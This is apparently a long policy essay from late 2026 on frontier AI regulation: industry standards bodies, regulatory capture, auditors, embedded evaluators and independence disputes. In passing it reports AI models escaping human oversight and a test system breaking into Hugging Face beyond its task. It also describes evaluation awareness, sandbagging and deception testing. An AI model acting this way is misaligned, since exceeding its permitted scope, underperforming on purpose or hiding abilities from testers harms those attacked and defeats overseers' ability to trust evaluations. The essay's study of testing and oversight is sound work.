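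Altman's proposal would be harder to enforce than the precedents he cites, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the rules for aviation safety. Inspectors can visit an enrichment plant or examine an aircraft, but outsiders can barely see into the data centres where companies train their models. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. That board coordinates national financial regulators but cannot compel them. Analysts at Brookings, a think tank, point out that international financial standards worked because those who ignored them were punished. National regulators enforced the rules on bank capital, and countries that broke the rules on money laundering risked being blacklisted. The analysts want any AI standard to have comparable force.

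### Who endorsed Hassabis's plan

Unusually for a policy paper, this one was praised by many heads of competing companies. Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it "a good starting point for discussions". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the framework "excellent", Axios reported. Kahn's list of supporters also includes Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block, and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI. Sacks usually opposes anything resembling a licence for technology companies, and he preferred the plan to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

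The proposal drew such broad support partly because Hassabis left so much open. Sacks could support it as a body that keeps the government at a distance, and Clark as one that brings in outside testers. None of the supporters had promised money or a model. Martin Peers of The Information, a technology news site, listed the compliments and concluded that they "won't get us far".

### Money, entry and foreign rivals

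Critics first objected that a body funded by fees from the companies it tests has a reason to go easy on them. FINRA's record gives this worry some support. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerages over investors. Brad Bennett, who used to run its enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, though its count is open to challenge because it advises firms that litigate over securities and worked from public information.

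Hassabis's answer, as he told Axios, is a board with a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. This would help, but FINRA's board already has a majority of public members, and Warren and Bennett were describing FINRA with that majority in place. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that independent members can also acquire conflicts of interest over time. FINRA can withstand the loss of one brokerage because thousands support it, but an AI body might depend on five or six companies, any of which could threaten to leave.

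The Council on Foreign Relations suggests a better safeguard, in which developers pay for shared testing equipment and only funders outside the industry pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies could then cover the expensive part without buying influence over the definitions. Somebody would still have to find the outside money, and a shortage of public money was one reason for turning to industry.

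Smaller companies have a different complaint, which is about who controls the standards. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and would put representatives of open-source developers on the board. The exemption addresses the cost to small companies but not Gomez's question about who writes the rules, because a company that reached the frontier would have to pass tests that its established rivals had helped to write.

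Foreign developers would have even less reason to take part. Hassabis would apply the rules to frontier models from any country, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that the only incentive he offers is access to the American market. That incentive is absent during the voluntary stage. China has called for a global organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States, and America's allies may also hesitate to rely on an American test.

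Kahn replies on Hassabis's behalf that a strict American test of AI could gain the same standing as the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration, which many countries rely on when they approve medicines. He acknowledges that the comparison fails for a government that builds a model for its own military, because it has nothing to sell in America and no reason to submit the model. Openly released models are another gap. Hassabis warned Axios that within 18 months dangerous abilities could exist in open-source models beyond any government's control. A compulsory test might keep American companies from offering such a model, but people could still download it from abroad.

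### What existed by December 2026

Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted the body to be running "before year-end", and that his talks with the administration had gone well. Three days after his essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop that plan, under which the SEC would oversee the new body.

The plan then stalled. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it went further. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would pursue industry standards "with or without government support", and that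 these should complement, not replace, compulsory federal rules.

By late September the three companies were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that nobody had defined its enforcement powers. The working group had not settled whether the authority would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, though some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for the job. The group had discussed possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet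 approached everyone on its list.

This is much less than Hassabis proposed. No agency could veto the authority's rules the way the SEC can veto FINRA's, and there would be no way for passing its assessments to become a condition of release. The group did not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round of assessments.

On 29 September the White House reached an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The agreement is voluntary and did not create a regulator. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and strong internal controls. "They're going to be policing each other," President Trump said (quoted in Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary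 "accord" on AI standards*). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

In early December, with less than a month left in Hassabis's timetable, there was no public sign that the Standards Authority had opened. The new body was supposed to pay better and work faster than CAISI, but CAISI was still the one testing models.

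## The case for binding rules that developers do not shape

By December 2026 developers had been asking for a common test for more than three years, and no federal law yet required an American company to take one. Some campaigners and researchers see the requests as part of the problem. They argue that because a voluntary test needs the developer's consent, the developer can bargain over its terms. If it then asks Congress to override state law, stricter state rules may disappear before anyone has built the common test that would replace them. A company can sincerely want a good test and still leave the public with less protection until one exists.

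### What consent gives the developer

In Britain, an early example, UK AISI had no power to make developers give it access to their models. In May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) cited press reports that three of the four leading developers had not given UK AISI the access it wanted to their newest models before release. (The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British think tank that studies how technology affects society.) When UK AISI did get access, it could usually send prompts to a model but not examine its training data. A company could also alter a model after the test, so the public might use a version that officials had not examined.

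Access has improved since then, but only because developers chose to allow it, and they could choose otherwise.

It is harder to observe how consent affects what tests cover. The Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to dozens of people who work on AI evaluation, and to safety experts from industries such as pharmaceuticals. Many of the evaluators said that current practice suited companies better than it suited the public or regulators. Inside the large companies, commercial pressure favoured testing for performance and embarrassing failures over testing for failures that might do more damage to society. The institute's longer study, *Under the radar?* (2024), drew on interviews with 16 experts from developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society. It found that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company struggled to get access, and interviewees said that test results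 did not always change what a company released. The 16 interviews, from early 2024, show that people who did the work had noticed these problems, but not how common the problems were or whether they persist.

Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) examined how six developers let outside researchers study their models. It concluded that because the companies ran the access programmes, they could favour research that matched their priorities or threatened their business less. Developers can have this kind of influence without making threats. In 2023, British officials decided that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them.

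Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies the same reasoning to Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn for similar work, he argues, they would eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earned as much, the money would probably come from Anthropic's investors. Karpf was writing in September, when Anthropic was offering to do this voluntarily. Amodei's November outline would make it a legal requirement, which addresses Karpf's objection about government force but not the one about pay.

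### Agreeing to a test and passing it

OpenAI asked California to treat an agreement with CAISI as compliance with state law. Critics objected that agreeing to be evaluated is not the same as meeting a standard. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds distinguishes "harmonization" from "substitution". Authorities that harmonise their rules agree on definitions and remove duplicate paperwork, but each can still enforce its own law. Under substitution, a company that satisfies one authority no longer has to answer to the other. OpenAI used the language of harmonisation in its letter, but the arrangement it requested was substitution.

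CAISI's agreements were poor substitutes for a state law because they covered only particular tests, mostly of risks to national security. The results might be classified, and California could not enforce anything that followed from them. The state would have known that OpenAI had given federal testers access to its models, but not necessarily what the testers found or what the company did about it.

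The European Code of Practice, the other route OpenAI proposed, was a better candidate because it is backed by a binding law. nomadsvagabonds objects that California would have had no such law to rely on if it had accepted the Code in place of its own rules. California's bill, SB 53, also required companies to publish their safety procedures, which the Code left optional.

### Removing the old rules before the new test exists

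OpenAI's 2026 blueprint improved on the letter because it would require CAISI to examine each of the most capable models. But a statute can override state laws the day it takes effect, while a reliable test might take years to build. The Institute for Security and Technology considers this delay the blueprint's main hazard. The evaluations, transparency reports and audits all depend on methods that nobody has yet developed, and the private assessors who would do some of the work do not exist either. If Congress enacted preemption first, there could be a period in which "operative state law is gone and the federal regime cannot yet function".

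Unsettled definitions could prolong that period. The blueprint's rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which it does not define. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. CAISI would also develop the missing methods with the companies it was measuring, which would give developers another chance to influence the test.

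In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz calls the blueprint a serious starting point, but he worries that Congress might override state law on every frontier risk and then never act again. To reduce that danger, he would limit preemption to state rules that closely resemble the new federal ones. Congress could also leave state laws in force until CAISI had shown that it could test major models on time.

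Amodei has offered some evidence of how much developers' requests have delayed regulation. In August 2026, he wrote on X that six months earlier most of his own industry had still been pushing to override all state regulation, with no apparent federal approach to replace it. According to nomadsvagabonds, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and others had pledged more than $100 million to fight state rules.

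Yet California passed SB 53 despite OpenAI's letter. Less than three weeks after the letter, legislators dropped the bill's compulsory outside audits and raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, but there is no evidence that the letter caused this. In Washington, politicians bear much of the responsibility for the inaction there. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the executives' September warnings ran into "political intransigence". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) pointed out that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slower pace.

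Britain may be a better case for the delay argument. Its voluntary scheme began in 2023, and the government was still preparing to consult on an AI bill in August 2025, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). A working voluntary scheme can make a law seem less urgent, but nobody has shown that Britain would have legislated sooner without the scheme.

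### A government standard with developers as advisers

On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to US Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer, and to other senators. They wanted any federal law to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as groups that work mainly on AI safety. Five individuals also signed, including New York assemblyman Alex Bores, but no AI developer did. Two years earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation had joined technology companies in asking Congress for an institute to lead on voluntary standards.

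The signatories explained their harder line by citing whistleblowers' accounts and that summer's incidents, in which AI models escaped human oversight and committed cybersecurity crimes. They welcomed the companies' recent promises of transparency but thought these would reach "only as far as tech companies will allow", so they asked for compulsory, independent audits. They also wanted Congress to set a minimum standard that states could exceed, and not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

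The letter leaves the Senate to decide which agency should write the standards, what the pass mark should be and what should happen to a model that fails. It also does not explain how officials would write technical rules without help from the companies that know the models best.

In medicines regulation, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, drug companies often help regulators choose the measures used to judge a treatment in a clinical trial. This keeps the standards workable and up to date, but the regulator still decides whether the product may go on sale. In voluntary AI testing, the developer makes that decision. The comparison suggests that a sensible system would let developers advise on the rules but give a public authority the final say, so "rules that developers do not shape" is too strong a description.

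The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted British regulators to have legal powers to demand access to models and training data and to block unsafe releases. It estimated that established safety regulators usually cost more than £100 million a year, and thought regulating AI might cost more. The money could come from fees or levies on industry, as it does in medicine and finance. Google and Hassabis also want industry to pay. A company that dislikes a result cannot withhold a levy fixed by law, as it could a voluntary contribution.

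The same research exposes a serious weakness in the medicines model. A drug regulator knows roughly how doctors will use a new medicine, but a general-purpose model can end up in thousands of products, and a laboratory test is weak evidence of how safe each of them will be. Of three possible uses of evaluations, the Ada Lovelace Institute therefore ranked exploratory research as the most practical in 2024, investigations of particular models or companies second, and licensing or compulsory testing before release last. Its researchers wanted a power to block models, but they considered the available tests less suited to that purpose than to the other two. They argued that evaluations would improve if regulators stated what they needed and companies had a legal incentive to take the results seriously. That may be right, but in the meantime a regulator would sometimes have to block or clear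 a model on weak evidence.

### Two opposite accusations of capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, thinks the danger is rules that are too strict. In an October 2025 post, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge when Amodei published his outline for legislation at the end of November 2026. According to VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

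He argues that the same cost weighs more heavily on a small company than on a large one. If an assessment cost $5 million (an invented figure), it would take a third of the annual revenue of a start-up with $15 million, but less than 0.01 per cent of Anthropic's, which was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. A large company might gladly pay if the same cost kept its smaller rivals out of the market.

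Karpf also accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that suit it, but he fears that the industry will end up regulating itself. He thinks letting AI companies design their own regulation is a mistake, even if their leaders mean well. The two accusations could both be true, because a law could demand expensive paperwork that deters start-ups and still let the largest companies release whatever they like.

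Judging either accusation requires a definition of capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, both of Harvard, say capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016) reports a discussion of how to distinguish this from mere influence. Some scholars use the word more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. The coalition's letter would also count as attempted capture under that definition, so the narrower one is more useful here.

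To establish capture, Carpenter and Moss require more than proof that a company lobbied for a rule and would profit from it. In ProMarket, Carpenter treats capture as a matter of degree and suggests measuring how far special interests have pulled policy away from the purpose of a statute, which he takes to represent the public interest. Evidence for Sacks's charge would have to show that a test imposed heavy costs on smaller rivals for little gain in safety, and that leading developers had sought this result. Evidence for Karpf's charge might show that officials loosened a standard whenever a leading company failed it, or that evaluators who hoped for jobs at a developer went easy on its models. Congress has not passed a law on frontier testing, so there is no statutory purpose to compare with the outcome, and for now critics can at most show that a company has attempted capture.

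Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026, under which evaluators would certify themselves, is the best evidence for Karpf's version. But by the end of November, Amodei was proposing that the government license private testers.

In March 2026 Sacks himself allowed that Anthropic might have acted for ideological reasons rather than to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site. That weakens the case that the company intended regulatory capture. Capture could still happen easily in AI because companies know far more than officials, the technology changes quickly, and a few developers hold most of the resources. Officials who turn to those companies for expertise may adopt their views without any corruption.

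Keeping developers out of rulemaking would not remove every special interest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of lawyers, health care providers, universities and media companies. They too could press a powerful central regulator for protection.

### The developers' reply

Amodei answered the accusation in August 2026, writing that whether regulation concentrates power depends on what it contains. He said Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts developers below $500 million in revenue. He also wanted CAISI to test frontier models more rigorously than models behind the frontier, which would give challengers an advantage. He added that fair institutions can spread power more widely, much as courts protect vulnerable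 people better than mob justice does.

The exemptions answer the argument about fixed costs well, provided they stay in the law. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks complained in October that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" because it counted models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. A fixed computing threshold does cover more companies as computing becomes cheaper. Anthropic's public proposal of June avoided much of this problem by covering only developers that also had high revenue or research spending. But exemptions reduce safety, since people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

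Sacks also objected in August to any new agency for AI, which he called a "DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers. He predicted that it would create long queues for approval and give China an advantage. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, accepts that large companies usually comply with rules more easily. But he notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety laws, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The restaurants show that regulation and competition can coexist, though a kitchen inspection costs far less than a full evaluation of a frontier model.

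Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Harmless models would then not have to wait to be tested, and officials would not have to agree on a test. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability as the part of OpenAI's blueprint that could attach consequences to breaking the other duties, though also as the hardest part to define. But courts award damages only after the harm has happened, and no developer could compensate the victims of an epidemic.

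## The case for many testers and methods that keep changing

OpenAI, Hassabis and the campaigners for binding rules disagree about who should write the test, but all their plans require someone who can write a good one. Sceptics doubt that anyone can yet. They fear that a single government test would lock in immature methods, give developers a known target to train for, and leave nobody else to catch what the tester missed. They prefer several testers who change their methods as the models change.

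### Immature methods

Even official testers are cautious about their own methods. When UK AISI explained how it designs evaluations, it said it wanted to start a conversation rather than offer "robust recommendations".

Much of what evaluators know concerns models that answer questions. AI agents are harder to test because they act over long periods, deal with users and other software, and pursue open-ended goals. Evaluators cannot list everything an agent might do in a day's work the way they can list the right answers to 600 chemistry questions. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) concluded in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* that many existing practices suit agents badly. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, complained that many evaluations look only at performance and leave out, for instance,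 how often a model creates security flaws in software or how much its responses vary. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) call current evaluation practice "strikingly thin" and want continuing evaluation instead of one-off tests.

Evaluators may also be testing at the wrong time. In the summer of 2026, a system running on OpenAI's models was taking a test of hacking ability when it found a security loophole and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own test, according to Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. Outside evaluators then usually received the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught this incident, which arose much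 earlier in development. Apollo, a London company that tests models for deception, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to place its own evaluators inside developers, but the order of events supports it. A rule requiring one thorough test of each finished model would have missed the danger, and the compulsory evaluation in OpenAI's blueprint still comes just before release.

Immature methods are a reason to keep revising tests, but a weak reason to go without them. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim adapts a statistician's remark about models to say that all evaluations are wrong, but some are useful. He warns against ignoring evaluations as much as against trusting them.

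Changing methods also makes scores harder to compare. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives examples from developers' own reports. On one set of science questions, Anthropic switched between averaging five attempts and averaging ten. On a mathematics contest, OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers for one model and the most common of eight for a later one, and eventually let its models use tools. A reader who sees the score rise cannot tell how much of the gain came from the model. Testers could reduce this problem by running both the old and new methods on at least one model each time they make a change.

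### Training to a known test

A developer that knows the test questions can raise a model's score without improving the ability being tested. Secret questions that change often, as in Hassabis's plan, would keep models from memorising the answers. But a developer could still learn the style of the test and train on similar tasks, which could raise the score faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

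Secrecy helps less when a model can recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) calls this "evaluation awareness", the ability to tell testing from real use and behave differently, for instance more safely. A model might also perform badly on purpose to hide an ability, which evaluators call sandbagging. New questions don't help if the model can recognise the test by its format. A single official test would probably be the easiest to recognise, since every model would face it, while several testers would at least vary the format. Apollo proposes deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, where signs of deception may be visible even when the answers look harmless.

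Jake Taylor, who helped establish the American institute at NIST in 2023, is less worried about publishing tests. Taylor points to cryptography, where the algorithms that protect federal systems are public and people trust them partly for that reason. The comparison supports publishing a test's procedure, such as how many attempts a model gets and how testers score them. It works less well for the questions, because public encryption algorithms still rely on each user's secret key, and nothing about a public question is secret once a model has trained on the answer.

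### One tester's blind spot

Different risks call for different expertise. METR, a research institute in Berkeley, specialises in testing whether models could copy themselves and keep running without human help, and Apollo specialises in testing for deception. An expert in nerve agents might test a model's knowledge of chemistry well and never notice that it was misleading its users. If ten governments adopted that expert's test, all ten would miss the deception. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

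Adding testers helps only if they do something different. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, distinguishes between confirming a developer's work and testing its robustness. Confirming the work means checking how the developer ran its tests and whether the conclusions follow, perhaps by repeating the tests. Testing robustness means examining the same safety claims by other methods. Repeating a flawed test can reproduce the flaw, but a different method might expose it. A second tester therefore adds more when it is less likely to share the first tester's mistakes.

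### Warner's proposal: one standard, many testers

The proposal to spread testing among many organisations appeared early in the British debate. In February 2024, a week after developers' complaints about slow British tests became public, Marc Warner, head of the London company Faculty AI, argued that the new institute should focus on setting standards. Other governments and companies could then do the red teaming, in which specialists simulate misuse of a model. If the institute tried to test everything itself, he said, it could be "on the hook" for a growing number of models and build up a backlog. The Guardian's *Marc Warner, CEO of London-based Faculty AI, sees new body* also reported that the institute had just acknowledged that it could not test "all released models" and would focus on the most advanced.

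Faculty had contracts to help the institute test models, so a larger market for outside testing might have brought it more business. Warner was still right about capacity, and OpenAI later proposed something similar when it asked CAISI to certify private assessors. But his plan does more to relieve the staff shortage than to bring in new ideas for testing. Testers who all follow the same standard can all miss the same danger, and the institute would still have to write that standard using its current, immature methods.

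### Auditors who choose their own methods

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system in which testers have more freedom. Private auditors, some commercial and some non-profit, would check developers' claims about safety and security. They would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally, because a model can cause harm before any customer sees it.

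Auditors would need much more access than a chat window provides. Depending on the purpose of the audit, they could examine a model's internals, how the company trained it and how the company allocates computing power. They could also read records of the company's decisions and interview its staff. For the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team might work at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

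Every audit would follow a standard process, but auditors would choose their methods, set their own measures of success and widen the audit if they found something unexpected. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Because AI systems change constantly, auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer held.

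If auditors use different methods, readers need some way to judge how far to trust each report. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels":

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the company. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
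- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company itself.

The levels describe confidence in an audit, so two auditors could reach the same level using different methods. They also show that no current audit can rule out that a developer is deceiving its auditors. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which already do this kind of work and would be obvious candidates for more of it.

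Several audits of one company could also disagree, and some evaluators want the public to know when they do. On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter about evaluators who work inside developers. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks each company to host several organisations with different expertise and to encourage them to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. A government that received only one test result would not know that another competent tester might have reached the opposite conclusion.

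By then, the heads of leading AI companies had promised to admit such "embedded" evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the British research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choices but noted that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

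### Who accredits and pays the evaluators

Outside evaluators usually work under contracts with the companies they examine. According to Brundage and colleagues, the terms are rarely public, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her they had to be careful because "we want them to let us back in". Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) quotes her asking what evaluators were leaving unsaid to keep their access and contracts.

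Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose to break this link in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to fund the system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each company. Auditors would then have less reason to fear that reporting problems would lose them the next contract, and companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor.

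The scheme's weak point is that it is opt-in, so a company that dislikes its assigned auditors could decline to join. Political pressure is another danger. Garcia and Siegel Singh favour overseeing private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have, in their view, made federal agencies less independent. But their clearinghouse would be under direct government oversight, and whoever controlled it could influence which auditors got work. CAISI's informal reporting to a White House office has raised the same worry.

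Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a simpler solution, a pool of money from developers that the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Philanthropy has paid for much of the work so far, but it is unpredictable and too small. With a pool, no company would pay its own assessor directly, but the industry would still control the money unless outsiders decided how to spend it.

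Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of public companies. The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction.

In September 2026 California's Governor Newsom signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators. As Bauer-Kahan first proposed it, the registry bill required auditors to enrol with the state but did not dictate how they did their checks, according to the California Senate's *Too many AI cooks in the kitchen?*. Draft legislation on verification bodies, which AI Among Humans quotes in a set of slides, would have let a commission withdraw a verifier's status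 if advances in technology made its methods obsolete, so verifiers would have had to keep updating their methods.

### The 2026 dispute over independence

In 2026 the evaluators' independence became a political question. METR had investigated the Hugging Face incident, and one of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who soon afterwards joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Axios that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, and METR has said that it takes no money from frontier developers. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives still considered the existing evaluators too close to the companies. Critics also objected to the evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement whose donors fund much AI safety work.

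Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the problem lies in the structure of the field. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the evaluators, and staff who move among all three kinds of organization. He asks how people would react if oil companies had similar ties to the groups that assessed them.

Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence. Under AEF-1, evaluators report whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor, so a recent employee or someone with a job offer can answer no. Bak-Coleman found that when METR assessed Anthropic before the company's stock market listing, one evaluator was discussing a job there, but the checklist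 still recorded "No". The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also notes that Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in 2025, is now assessing Anthropic's rival OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not automatically rule out the work.

None of these cases shows that a personal or financial tie changed a result, and METR itself disclosed that its evaluator was in talks with Anthropic. But a standard for independence should cover job offers, and longer disclosure periods would add little burden for evaluators.

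The evaluators' defenders reply that expertise in frontier AI is rare, so some movement of staff is unavoidable. A reader's comment on Alfour's *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* compares AI with finance, where regulators also hire from the industry, and recommends judging evaluators by their decisions rather than their associations. This would be fair if outsiders could see the decisions. They can criticise a published conclusion, but they cannot easily tell when an evaluator chose not to run a test or somebody softened a sentence.

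Twelve organisations with the same funders, former colleagues and ideas about danger may also have the same blind spots, even if nobody is biased in favour of a developer. A more varied group would need testers from outside this circle, such as security contractors and product-safety laboratories, although they may know less about how frontier models behave.

### From access to evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states another objection. An evaluator could have a desk, a staff badge and access to every document at a company and still produce only a general impression of it. Evaluators do need better access, though. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues' *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found that outsiders often get limited access to models, little information and not much time. The European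 Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

To get evidence, evaluators need a claim that their findings could disprove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore builds the work around verifying or disproving developers' safety claims. Suppose a company says that its monitoring covers every AI agent it uses internally. An evaluator could list those agents, compare the list with the monitoring logs and look for gaps. A report that the evaluator spent three months at the company and saw nothing alarming would be much weaker evidence, because readers could not tell what the evaluator would have noticed. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack resources or companies give their findings little weight.

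A developer that writes the claims to be checked can make them easy to satisfy, and if evaluators each write their own, their reports may be impossible to compare. Evaluators need some agreement about what to check and how to report it, even if they remain free to choose their methods.

### A common minimum with free testing above it

Some people would therefore standardise part of the work. UK AISI describes practices that an international network of institutes agrees on, including reports detailed enough for others to replicate the results, and quality checks even when resources are short. These practices leave testers free to choose their questions. Taylor would go further and have CAISI publish a set of standard tests alongside its classified ones, starting with biological defence, child safety and the origin of AI-generated material. Federal agencies could then require suppliers to show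 which properties they had checked, how, and with how much uncertainty. NIST has run a similar scheme for encryption products since 1995.

Of the four layers of a common test, government would settle which risks everyone must cover and how they report the results, but only a small part of how to test. Independent evaluators would look for whatever the official tests missed. This answers most of the objection to a single test, if officials revise the minimum regularly. It also gives companies part of the predictability they want. But developers might treat the minimum as sufficient and spend little on anything beyond it. Brundage and his co-authors similarly fear that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

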